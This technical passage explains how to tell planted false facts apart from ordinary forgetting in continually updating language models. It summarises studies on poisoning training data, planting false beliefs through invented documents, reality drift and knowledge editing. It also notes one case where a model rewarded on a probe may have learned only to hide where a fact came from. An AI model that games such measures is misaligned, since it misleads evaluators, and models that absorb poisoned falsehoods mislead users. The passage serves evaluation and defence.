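An evaluator can detect a silent change in the grader with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already marked. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current grader re-mark items from such a set throughout the run. The answers never change, so if their marks shift beyond the usual random variation, the grader has changed. The method detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. For a self-updating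 model, the anchor set should include answers from both early and late checkpoints, because the grader may handle a damaged model's writing differently.

The simplest protection against changes in the grader is to save every answer and grade the whole run at the end with a single version. Shuffling the answers and hiding their checkpoint numbers prevent the grader from treating early and late ones differently.

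### The belief margin

For a question q, the belief margin introduced earlier can be written as

M = log p(true answer | q) − log p(false answer | q)

Churina and colleagues also use this measure. Suppose that in one version of the stream Tessaly stays in Leeds, but three false articles placing it in Dublin arrive between updates 40 and 120.

| Update | Probability of Leeds | Probability of Dublin | Belief margin | Spoken answer |
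|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 | Leeds |
| 60 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.83 | Leeds |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.14 | Leeds |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Leeds |
| 120 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | Leeds |

The model gives the same answer throughout, even as Leeds goes from 12 times as likely as Dublin to 1.3 times as likely. The control run is still necessary because unrelated updates can also shrink the log-probability margin between the two answers. If the control copy's margin is 2.20 at update 120, the false articles account for about 1.91 of the 2.19 drop.

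*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure for what a chatbot has stored about a user, and works out how small pushes add up. Suppose that a share ρ of the updates bring unsupported evidence for the false value, each lowering the margin by γ on average, while the rest leave it unchanged. After T updates the expected margin is

M₀ − ργT

With a starting margin of 2.48, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the margin reaches zero after about 50 updates. The formula describes a stored record that adds up evidence. The margin may not decline as evenly in a model that learns by updating its weights.

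Some products don't reveal probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering may give a different answer from the one its immediate probabilities favored. In both cases the evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 20 attempts give "Leeds" 12 times and "Dublin" once, the margin is log(12.5/1.5), or 2.12. The 0.5 added to each count avoids dividing by zero when an answer never appears. This estimate is rough, and it is more useful averaged over many probes than for any single fact.

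### Longer answers and more than two candidates

Each extra token can only lower an answer's log-probability or leave it unchanged, so longer answers tend to score worse. Some researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, but this can reverse the result. Suppose the true answer is "York", a single token with a log-probability of −2.0, and the false answer is "Stratford-upon-Avon", with five tokens at −1.6, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. "York" has the higher total, −2.0 against −2.3, but dividing by the number of tokens raises the false answer's score to −0.46 and leaves "York" at −2.0.

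| Method | York | Stratford-upon-Avon | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.30 |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −0.46 | −1.54 |

The sum correctly reflects that the model is slightly more likely to write "York". The average favours the longer name because its ending is easy to predict once the model has written "Stratford". The best solution is to choose false answers with the same number of tokens as the true ones. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator should use one method throughout and track how the margin changes from its value at release. Churina and colleagues used the sum, and nearly all their answers were a single token.

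A two-way comparison also ignores every other answer. If the model gives Leeds a probability of 0.20, Dublin 0.05 and Birmingham 0.50, the margin between Leeds and Dublin is large, at 1.39, but the model is most likely to answer "Birmingham". The evaluator should therefore also record the probability of the true answer and compare it with that of the most probable wrong answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact more broadly. For each question they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

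K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

They then average K over different wordings of the question. With two correct forms, "Leeds" and "the city of Leeds", and five wrong cities, there are ten pairs. If "Leeds" scores higher than all five cities and "the city of Leeds" scores higher than three, K is 0.8. In their experiment, however, they used only one wording per question, because they sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions.

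The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from this activity whether an answer was correct. Across three models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with this classifier than with output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So a fact that disappears from a model's answers may still be recoverable from its weights.

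### *Layer of Truth*: tracking 52 facts through false training

Churina and colleagues tracked the belief margin during long training on false claims. They started with 212 facts from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation. GPT-5 generated a plausible false answer for each, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and people checked these answers. To limit computation, they trained on false claims about only 52 of the facts, written in the style of news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media posts and academic articles.

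They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for about 12,000 steps. The poison rate, here the share of training texts that gave the false answer, was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. They classed each model's answer as correct if it matched the true answer, poisoned if it matched the false one, and ambiguous if it matched neither. The last column below gives the average margin on the first token of the answer for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training.

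| Poison rate | Poisoned answers, all four models | Average margin, 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | about 3 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 0.9 | above 55% | about −4.5 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | about −7.3 |

The highest share of poisoned answers was about 64%, in the 7-billion-parameter model. Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% across poison rates, so Churina and colleagues conclude that training on false information replaced facts instead of making the models unsure. This is plausible, but the ambiguous share could also have stayed steady if some answers went from correct to ambiguous while others went from ambiguous to poisoned. The ambiguous class also mixes refusals, garbled text and other wrong answers, which can have different causes.

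At a poison rate of 0.5, the average margin was already negative, even though only about a third of the written answers were poisoned. The feedback experiment showed a similar gap between multiple-choice and open answers.

#### Abrupt flips

The models' preferences held for long stretches and then switched quickly to the false answer. At a poison rate of 1.0, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, which is at most about a million tokens at the batch size the researchers used. Across model sizes and poison rates, the models tended to resist the false answer or switch to it on the same few questions, so a test with only a handful of probes could easily mislead.

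Part of this abruptness may come from how the researchers plotted the results. They counted how many margins had fallen below zero, and even a margin that declines smoothly crosses zero at a single moment. If many facts start with similar margins, those margins will cross zero at about the same time. Plotting the margins themselves would distinguish a sudden change from a slow one that has just reached the threshold. An evaluator also needs frequent checkpoints. Churina and colleagues saved one after every tenth of the run and more around the first flips.

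#### Where the false answers appear inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the 3-billion-weight model. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the numbers from a middle layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. At poison rates of 0.5 and above, the preference for the false answer was concentrated in layers 25 to 36. On the question of which animal runs fastest, a late checkpoint still scored "cheetah" above "tiger" through layer 24, but the order reversed at around layer 28, and "tiger" scored much higher by the last layer.

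That pattern might suggest that the model keeps the true answer internally and loses it only near the output, but the averages support this less strongly. The average preference in the middle layers was close to zero, with wide variation between questions, and it had also been close to zero early in the run. A reading near zero could mean that the logit lens can't yet detect either answer in those layers.

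Churina and colleagues then tried to undo the change by patching. They ran the same question through a clean copy and a poisoned copy, then replaced the poisoned copy's activations with the clean copy's at one layer, at the last position of the question. They counted a fact as rescued if the margin was no longer negative. Patching restored the true preference in 33.3% of cases in one comparison and 56.8% at best. It worked best in late layers and helped less when the false preference was strong.

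The result is hard to interpret because a patch near the end of the stack inserts a nearly finished answer from the clean model, so the patch can succeed even if the false training changed weights in many other places. The researchers treat the result as evidence that these layers are involved, but don't claim that they are the only cause.

#### What the narrow corpus means for the results

The training corpus covered only these 52 facts. Training ran for 12,000 steps with four texts each, which is about 48,000 texts, or more than 900 per fact. Even at a poison rate of 0.1, training included roughly 90 false texts about each fact. The example stream has at most a few false articles per fact among thousands on other subjects, so these percentages can't predict how much false information a model will absorb from a mixed stream.

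The narrow corpus may also explain some of the wider damage. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the poisoned 3-billion-weight models averaged 12 to 16 percentage points below the original. A control model of the same size, trained on the same schedule without false claims, ended up about 15 to 17 points below. Churina and colleagues attribute the poisoned models' loss to the false content, but at this size, training on a narrow set of texts could account for all of it. The 7-billion-weight models lost 21 to 27 points, and the researchers describe no control run at that size.

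### Whether a stated answer is a belief

A model asked where Tessaly is can answer "Dublin" because it has learned one sentence, because it is following a note, or because it now treats Dublin as Tessaly's location in everything it does. The difference matters to users because a model that has only learned a sentence might still send a parcel to Leeds.

Early in training on false facts, some of Churina and colleagues' models could give reasons for their new answers. One explained that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later checkpoints often kept the false answer but, when asked for reasons, repeated themselves or produced unrelated text. The models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, but the planted falsehood replaced them less completely than in English.

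Slocum and colleagues developed a more systematic set of tests for how deeply a model holds a falsehood. One of their planted claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests cover three things:

| Property | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model uses the claim elsewhere | Ask for smart-oven code, for safety rules in a bakery, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget |
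| The claim survives challenge | Tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to criticise a text that states the claim, or have another model argue against it for four turns |
| The claim looks true internally | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity for known true and false statements, then apply it to the claim |

They used these tests to compare ways of planting false claims in a model. Knowledge editing did poorly on all of them, often changing one answer but not the others that should follow from it. Putting the claim in the prompt affected related tasks, but the model tended to give it up when challenged. Training on invented documents worked best, and the model kept most claims planted that way, both when argued with and when it reasoned for longer.

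The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An evaluator who ran only one test would have classed this falsehood as either fully absorbed or rejected.

Internal tests also have limits. A standard classifier treated most of the planted claims as true, while a stricter one, whose training included other planted claims, identified most of them as false but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that the style of the training documents may make a planted claim look different inside the model even if the model fully accepts it.

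Sutradhar and Roger study models that read a false fact in the prompt, and count a response as showing belief only if it acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. An evaluator could apply the same distinction to a product with stored memory. A response such as "According to my notes, Tessaly is in Dublin" misinforms the user but also shows where the error came from.

Because a model can learn to behave as if it believes something, Sutradhar and Roger also used a refined version of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. The signal was strong when the original model read a false fact, but it nearly disappeared in models that they had trained on thousands of facts, each supplied in the prompt. Those models still abandoned the false facts under pressure more often than models trained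 directly on documents about one particular fact.

They warn against training a model on the same measure later used to evaluate it. They rewarded one model for acting on the false facts without mentioning the prompt, and acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. The same problem can arise by accident in a self-updating product. If its developer accepts or rejects updates based on their probe scores, later versions will be the ones that happen to do well on those probes. The developer should use one set of questions to approve updates and a separate reference key to measure accuracy.

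### Reality drift

Training on false documents can also change how a model treats things those documents never mention. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) calls one form of this "reality drift", in which a model starts to treat unrelated fictional or made-up things as real.

The researchers give the model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They average the results over several wordings and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The test covers real things such as penicillin, well-known fiction such as the Millennium Falcon, and names the researchers invented. They measure separation as the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones.

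Nutter and colleagues trained models on invented documents describing an AI with a hidden habit, such as promoting animal welfare. The table gives the separation between real and made-up things, in percentage points, averaged over four such habits.

| Model | Before training | After training the finished model | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |

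One remedy is grafting, which means training an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model. Without grafting, the trained Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

Planting ordinary false facts caused less drift. With five false claims in Qwen3-14B, the separation fell from 87.3 to 67.4 without grafting and to 80.5 with it. The ungrafted figures are more relevant to a self-updating product, which usually trains the finished model. But most of the reports it trains on should be true, and nobody has yet shown how much reality drift that kind of training causes.

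A classifier applied to the models' internal activity also separated real from made-up things less clearly after training. In the written test, the gap had narrowed mainly because made-up things gained credibility. In Qwen3-14B, however, the classifier's average probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. An evaluator should therefore report the results for each group as well as the gap between them.

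Adding this test to the reference key takes few resources. Sutradhar and Roger used 24 real and 24 fictional things, with three wordings and three system prompts, which makes 432 short questions per checkpoint. The evaluator should give the control run the same test. Debates and practical tasks take far more resources, so the evaluator can limit them to the 100 planted falsehoods and run them at release, halfway through and at the end, with extra rounds for any fact whose margin has recently changed sign.

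## Separating absorbed errors from forgetting

Suppose that at update 300 the model answers "Dublin" when asked for Tessaly's head office, and its log lists three false articles it accepted that place the office there. The articles explain the answer "Dublin", but the model might have forgotten the correct answer, "Leeds", even without them, because thousands of articles on other subjects have also changed its weights. An evaluator can't determine this for a single fact, but can estimate how many losses each cause accounts for across a few hundred facts by running the same model through a stream without the falsehoods.

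### Three copies of the release version

The evaluator makes three copies of the release version and tests each with the same probes at the same checkpoints. The first copy stays frozen, so any change in its score must come from the test itself, such as a new grader or a different setting. The second copy is the control run, and the third learns from the stream that contains the falsehoods.

Research on unlearning, the removal of facts from trained models, uses a similar control. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) replays the same training stream without one set of facts to produce a model that never saw them but learned everything else.

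The grader puts each answer, including the control copy's, in one of four classes: right, planted value, other wrong value, or no answer. Searching answers for the planted word is not enough. Tian and Rizoiu found that one response could name both the true and the false capital, so they had two people label 660 answers without knowing how each model had been trained. The labelers agreed on 656.

### A worked example

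Suppose the evaluator plants falsehoods about 200 facts, all of which the release version answers correctly. The control stream has a true statement in place of each false one. The frozen copy still gets all 200 right at the end, and the other two copies finish as follows:

| Answer | Control run | Planted run |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 176 | 96 |
| Planted value | 2 | 84 |
| Other wrong value | 14 | 12 |
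| No answer | 8 | 8 |

The control copy, which was not exposed to any of the falsehoods, lost 24 right answers, so forgetting lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. The planted copy lost 104, or 52 points. The difference of 80 answers, or 40 points, is the loss caused by planting the falsehoods.

Every fact tested had been the target of a false claim, so an evaluator with only the planted run might blame those claims for the whole 52-point loss. The developer might then build a filter for false claims, but even one that caught them all would recover no more than about 40 points. The same raw loss could also come from a model that mostly forgets. If the control copy had finished with 110 right answers, forgetting would account for 45 points of the loss and planting for only 7. Changing how the model trains would then help far more than screening its articles.

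In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model trained on a false claim about the spleen lost 8.0 points on MMLU, and a matching copy trained on the truth lost 7.8 points.

Absorbed errors can also produce wrong answers that nobody planted, so not every loss beyond the planted answers is forgetting. In the capital-guessing game described earlier, Gemma-2-9B's answers led to the right city 88.1% of the time after training on true capitals and 61.7% after training on false ones. The false capital accounted for 10.3 of the 26.4 points lost. The other 16 or so went to cities that nobody had planted, because when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, together they can point to a third city.

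Both copies answer questions about the same facts, so the evaluator can also compare them fact by fact:

| Control copy's answer | Planted copy: right | Planted value | Other wrong | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94 | 74 | 5 | 3 | 176 |
| Planted value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other wrong | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| No answer | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Of the 84 planted answers, 74 concern facts that the control copy still gets right, and another eight concern facts that it also lost. This is why planted answers rose by 82 while right answers fell by only 80 compared with the control.

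In eight cases (5 + 3), the control copy is right and the planted copy gives some other wrong answer or none. The falsehoods may have caused these losses, but two copies trained on true statements would also disagree about a few facts. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second truthful copy, B, with a different random seed, and compared the first truthful copy, A, with the poisoned copy, P:

excess = T(A, P) − ½[T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

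Here T(A, P) is the share of cases in which A has one specified outcome and P has another. In the worked example, this is 8 out of 200, or 4%. If the two truthful copies differ in this way in seven cases in one direction and five in the other, their average is 3%. That leaves only one percentage point, or two facts, to attribute to the falsehoods. In the capital game, the excess of switches from the right city to an unplanted one was 11.0 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and 3.0 points for one with 1.5 billion.

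Multiple-choice probes add lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of all questions. The formula assumes that the model guesses afresh each time. A model that repeats its old guesses will flip less often, so subtracting the full 3% could hide some real forgetting.

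### Matching the control run

In the control stream, each false article needs a replacement of about the same length in the same position. Simply deleting the false articles is easier, but the control copy then trains less and probably forgets less. Suppose half the articles in a test are false, and a control copy trained on only the other half finishes with 188 right answers instead of 176. Forgetting would then appear to account for a loss of 6 points instead of 12, and planting for a loss of 46 instead of 40.

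The rest of the stream should be identical, because its subject matter affects what the model loses. Cho and colleagues trained one model on medical questions and a copy of it on a different task, with the same settings. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose by about six points for the model trained on medical questions and about one point for the copy.

Even with equal numbers of articles, the updates can differ in size. Text to which the model assigns low probability usually produces a larger gradient, so training on "Dublin" tends to move the weights further than training on "Leeds". *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which small, older models were taught 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. The models largely kept the original facts when the later ones were about invented subjects, but lost many of them, even unrelated ones,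 when the later facts contradicted what the models had learned. The amount of training could explain some of this, since fully fine-tuned models needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictory facts. But the damage also appeared in LoRA runs that used the same settings for both kinds of fact.

A planted falsehood can replace the fact it contradicts and also make the model forget other facts. If the control stream contains only statements the model already expects, the 40-point difference includes both effects. The evaluator can separate them by splitting the 200 facts in half. One copy of the model reads falsehoods about the first half and true statements about the second, and another copy reads the reverse. Each copy is the control for the half it read true statements about, and both train on the same number of contradictions. The evaluator should also record how far the weights move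 in each update to check that the updates are similar in size.

True replacements have a side effect too, because they reinforce the answer in the model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked 43 links between biological terms and database codes that a model got right before fine-tuning. The model was much more likely to lose the links left out of its training data than those included in it. A control copy trained on "Leeds" three times should likewise forget less than one trained on nothing about Tessaly.

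Suppose the evaluator adds a neutral control, which reads unrelated articles in place of the false ones and finishes with 168 right answers. Forgetting then accounts for 16 of the points lost and planting for 36. The calculation based on the truthful control is also correct, but that control shows what would have happened if the articles had been accurate. The neutral control is the better guide to what a filter could achieve, because it shows what would have happened if a filter had blocked the false articles.

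### ForgetBench: following each fact over time

The worked example compares the copies only at the end of the run. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks when answers disappear. It applies 500 knowledge edits in sequence and, after every ten, tests the model on all the edits made so far. The results form a grid with a column for each edited fact and a row for each checkpoint. An entry is 1 if the model gives the new answer and 0 if it doesn't.

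Some edits change an invented person's age, for instance from 79 to 22. Others concern who followed whom or who posted what in a simulated social network, and these come with four answer options.

The forgetting curve, F(Δ), is the average of the entries for facts of age Δ, where age is the number of edits made since the fact was introduced. For example, when the model answers a question about edit 37 after edit 50, the fact has an age of 13. The half-life is the age at which the curve first falls to half its starting value. If the curve starts at 0.90 and passes through 0.47 at age 120 and 0.43 at age 130, linear interpolation gives 0.45 at age 125, so the half-life is 125 edits.

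Temporal consistency measures how often a right answer survives to the next checkpoint:

temporal consistency = 1 − (right answers lost by the next checkpoint) / (right answers with a next checkpoint)

A fact with the entries 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 has three right answers, each followed by another checkpoint. Two of them are lost by the next checkpoint, so the fact's consistency is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The benchmark pools these counts over all facts.

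The table shows the results for edits to people's ages in Qwen-2.5 7B.

| Editing method | New edits right | Older edits right | Half-life, in edits | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 92% | 88.5% | 452 | 0.792 |
| UltraEdit | 12% | 4.4% | 12 | 0.917 |
| WISE | 10% | 3.7% | 25 | 0.908 |
| MEMIT | 20% | 5.9% | 5 | 0.986 |

AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to changes that should not affect other stored facts, did by far the best, but its success depended on the model. Llama-3 8B got only 27.5% of older edits right, with a half-life of 39, while DeepSeek-R1 7B got 97.9% right and its curve never fell to half. However, the edits to DeepSeek-R1 had mostly tied each answer to one wording of the question. Accuracy was 93 points lower when Gu and colleagues reworded the questions, for instance from "How old is Benjamin White?" to "What is Benjamin White's age?"

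MEMIT has the highest temporal consistency in the table, although the model retains almost nothing. The measure does not count wrong answers, and Gu and colleagues attribute the high score to predictions that no longer change. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every question will answer correctly about a few people by luck and continue to do so.

The half-life can be similarly misleading because it depends on the starting level. On the social-network questions with DeepSeek-R1, WISE had a longer half-life than AlphaEdit (448 edits versus 368), but the model got only 42.5% of older edits right with WISE, compared with 78.4% with AlphaEdit. On the two Llama models, WISE scored 30% on new edits, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its half-life there means little.

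The curves are also less certain at high ages. With 50 checkpoints, the grid has 50 entries at age 0 but only five at age 450, all from the first 50 edits. If those edits were easy to retain, the curve could rise at the end without any memory getting stronger. Some of the social-network curves did rise with age. An evaluator can check whether early edits are unusual by shuffling the order of the facts and repeating the run.

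### What a right-or-wrong grid leaves out

Suppose two copies of a model answer the question about Tessaly's head office at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | First copy | Second copy | Entry in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | Leeds | 1 |
| 2 | Leeds | Leeds | 1 |
| 3 | Dublin | Birmingham | 0 |
| 4 | Dublin | Birmingham | 0 |
| 5 | Dublin | No answer | 0 |

If the stream contained a false article about Dublin, the first copy has probably absorbed an error and the second has probably forgotten the answer. Their grids are identical, so they can't be distinguished by forgetting curve, half-life, temporal consistency or any other statistic computed from the grid.

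A score of zero in ForgetBench can likewise mean that the model has returned to the old value for a person's age, confused two people, or stopped producing language. One edited model answered a question about someone's age with a row of commas. Gu and colleagues check for this last failure with a separate score, the share of real words in the output. For MEMIT on the Llama models, that share was 0.001 on the age questions, so those zeros reflect a broken model more than lost facts.

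Evaluators can separate absorbed errors from forgetting by storing the class of each answer, such as right or planted, instead of a 1 or 0, and plotting a curve for each class in both the control run and the planted run. They should measure a planted falsehood's age in updates since the first false article. If planted answers jump soon after that article in the planted run but stay flat in the control run, the model has absorbed the error. If right answers decline at the same rate in both runs, the cause is forgetting.

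### The twenty-write study

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the wrong answers in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, the study of twenty writes mentioned earlier as an example of a short test. They found traces of facts the model could no longer use.

The researchers taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, training a new LoRA on each one and merging it into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version of the experiment, the training data for each fact repeated a single sentence in two formats. In the other, it had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new, and some required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid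 while holding liquid nitrogen.

After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

A further experiment tested whether forgetting depended on the wording of the forgotten fact or of the facts learned later. The model learned one fact and then ten others, and the researchers varied the training on the first fact separately from the training on the other ten. The table shows accuracy on the first fact after all the training.

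| Training on the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the later facts changed accuracy by about 38 points, while how it learned the first fact made no clear difference. So to find out why a model lost a fact, an evaluator should examine the later updates, even those unrelated to that fact.

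#### What remained of the lost facts

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. They measured how much of the gain from learning the fact was still there:

share kept = (log-probability now − before learning) / (just after learning − before learning)

For example, if the log-probability of the Zorvathine sentence rises from −40 to −10 when the model learns it and later falls to −19.3, the model has kept 20.7/30, or 69%, of the gain.

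With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth write in 54 cases, where a case is one fact in one of three runs. In these cases, it had kept a median of 69% of the gain. The model gave 327 wrong answers in all, and 225 of them (69%) contained material from a fact it had learned later.

In the four-way classification, these answers would count as other wrong values. If the model is asked about Tessaly and names the city of a company it read about more recently, an evaluator can find that company in the log. The error is still forgetting, but the match suggests that newer material is interfering with recall of the old answer.

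#### Caveats

O'Neill and colleagues did not match the size of the updates. Training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and this difference may explain part of the gap between 1% and 46%. Stopping both kinds of training once the weights had moved equally far would test this, although the model might then have learned the facts less well in one case.

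General damage to the model may also account for some of the failures. The model's benchmark scores fell, as reported earlier, and its accuracy in applying a new fact supplied in its prompt dropped from 83.3% to 73.9%. With the original twenty facts back in the prompt, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required reasoning about them, so it could still use most facts it was given. But the researchers ran these checks on the model trained with varied examples, whereas the 54 failures come from training with repeated statements, which may have caused greater general damage.

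The 69% figure relies on one sentence per fact, and training on many short invented statements could make any sentence in that style more probable. An evaluator should therefore track similar sentences that the model has never read and subtract their gain in probability, or use the belief margin. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show the lost facts to be recoverable.

### Hidden and erased facts

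A fact missing from a model's answers may still be in its weights. A little retraining may bring back many such hidden facts at once, while the developer has to teach erased facts again one by one. Evaluators can test for facts in the weights only indirectly, but they can inspect a product's stored memory directly. If the note about Leeds is still there, either the software failed to retrieve it or the model failed to use it.

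#### Prompts that bring answers back

In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) use "pseudo forgetting" for cases where a model keeps an ability but the original instruction no longer triggers it. They trained models on a series of language tasks. When asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one model replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task.

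For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model had once answered correctly and now got wrong. They then used a search program to look for a string of meaningless text to add to each question. With these strings, the models again answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program searched separately for each question and targeted the right output. Such a search might force the right output even from a model that had never learned the task. Running the same search on questions the model never got right would test this. The experiment also covers skills, often with only a few possible labels, whereas a fact such as the location of a head office has many more possible answers.

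Sun and colleagues also gave the models the beginning of a correct line of reasoning. The first 20%, which revealed nothing essential about the answer, restored part of the lost performance in models with 7 to 13 billion weights. On two of the tasks, full recovery required the first 40% to 60%, which could have revealed the answer.

#### Retraining on other facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a more convincing test. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people until it could answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 others. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

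The researchers then retrained a copy on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no information about the people in the test, so any right answers had to come from facts already in the weights. Even at the end of training on the new people, when accuracy without this retraining was about 20%, the retrained copy scored 96%, which shows that the weights still contained nearly all the facts.

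An evaluator can use the same method on facts that the model knew at release and that never appeared in the stream. Suppose the model has lost 80 of them. The evaluator retrains one copy on 40 and tests it on the other 40, then does the reverse with a second copy. If the copies answer 60 of the 80 correctly, most of the loss was temporary. Before discarding the copies, the evaluator should also test each one on facts the model never knew, to see how many it gets right by guessing.

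Absorbed errors may respond differently to this kind of retraining. Tian and Rizoiu took a model trained on false capitals and gave it 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries. Answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. If retraining on other facts restores most lost answers but leaves the planted errors in place, that is evidence that the model absorbed the planted errors. The two experiments used different models and training, so nobody has yet shown that the method reliably separates the two kinds of error.

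#### Forgetting that reverses itself

Some facts that a model seems to have forgotten come back without retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people, with the answers about each group drawn from a different list. They then taught it about new people, using only answers from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

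Their explanation divides the change in the model's scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = shift shared by all the old facts + change specific to this fact

Suppose the model gives Leeds a score of 9 and Osaka a score of 7 as the location of Tessaly's head office. Training on a batch of articles about Japanese companies then adds 3 to the score of every Japanese city in every question about a head office. The model now answers "Osaka", although what it learned about Tessaly is intact. Subtracting the shared 3 points would restore the answer "Leeds". When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part in their small model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

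They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. From each weight matrix, they removed the largest single pattern in the change that training had made. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Recall recovered on its own only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as an invented person's employer. It kept falling when the new facts were about real products, probably because the shared shift stayed useful when the manufacturer could be partly guessed from the type of product. The researchers studied only one such model and expect recovery to be weaker with real data.

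A checkpoint taken just after the model trains on many similar articles could show a temporary drop in accuracy. The evaluator should wait several updates and retest the questions the model missed before counting those answers as permanently lost.

#### True answers behind edited ones

A model can retain a true answer even when it gives a planted false one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used ROME and MEMIT to replace true facts with false ones, for example changing the element that Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. To undo these edits, they trained a mask that sets selected weights in the edited layer to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others.

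The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer, depending on the model and the editing method. The original answer became more probable than the false one for 68% to 82% of the new edits. The mask had not been trained on those facts, so it could not have supplied the answers. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original fact by drawing too much of the model's attention to the new one.

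The main measure compares only two answers. A stricter measure checks whether the model's top prediction matched the original model's, and the mask succeeded on it in 60% to 78% of cases. The experiments covered single edits and batches of 1,000, but not long streams of edits. Ordinary fine-tuning also may not leave a pattern that one mask can remove.

### Cases that stay ambiguous

In the worked example, the planted copy lost 104 right answers. In 74 cases, it gave the planted value and the control copy was still right, which points to absorption. In another 12, both copies lost the answer and neither gave the planted value, which points to forgetting. The remaining 18 are unclear. In eight of them, only the planted copy gave the planted value, but the control copy had also lost the answer. In two, both copies gave the planted value. In the other eight, the planted copy gave neither the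 right answer nor the planted value, and the control copy was still right.

Similar doubts arise in most tests, and some checks can reduce them:

| Observation | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answer, but the control copy lost the fact too | The falsehood displaced the true answer, or filled a gap left by forgetting | See whether the true answer weakened before the first false article |
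| Both copies give the planted answer | It is a natural guess, or the shared stream contains an unnoticed falsehood | Search the stream for the claim |
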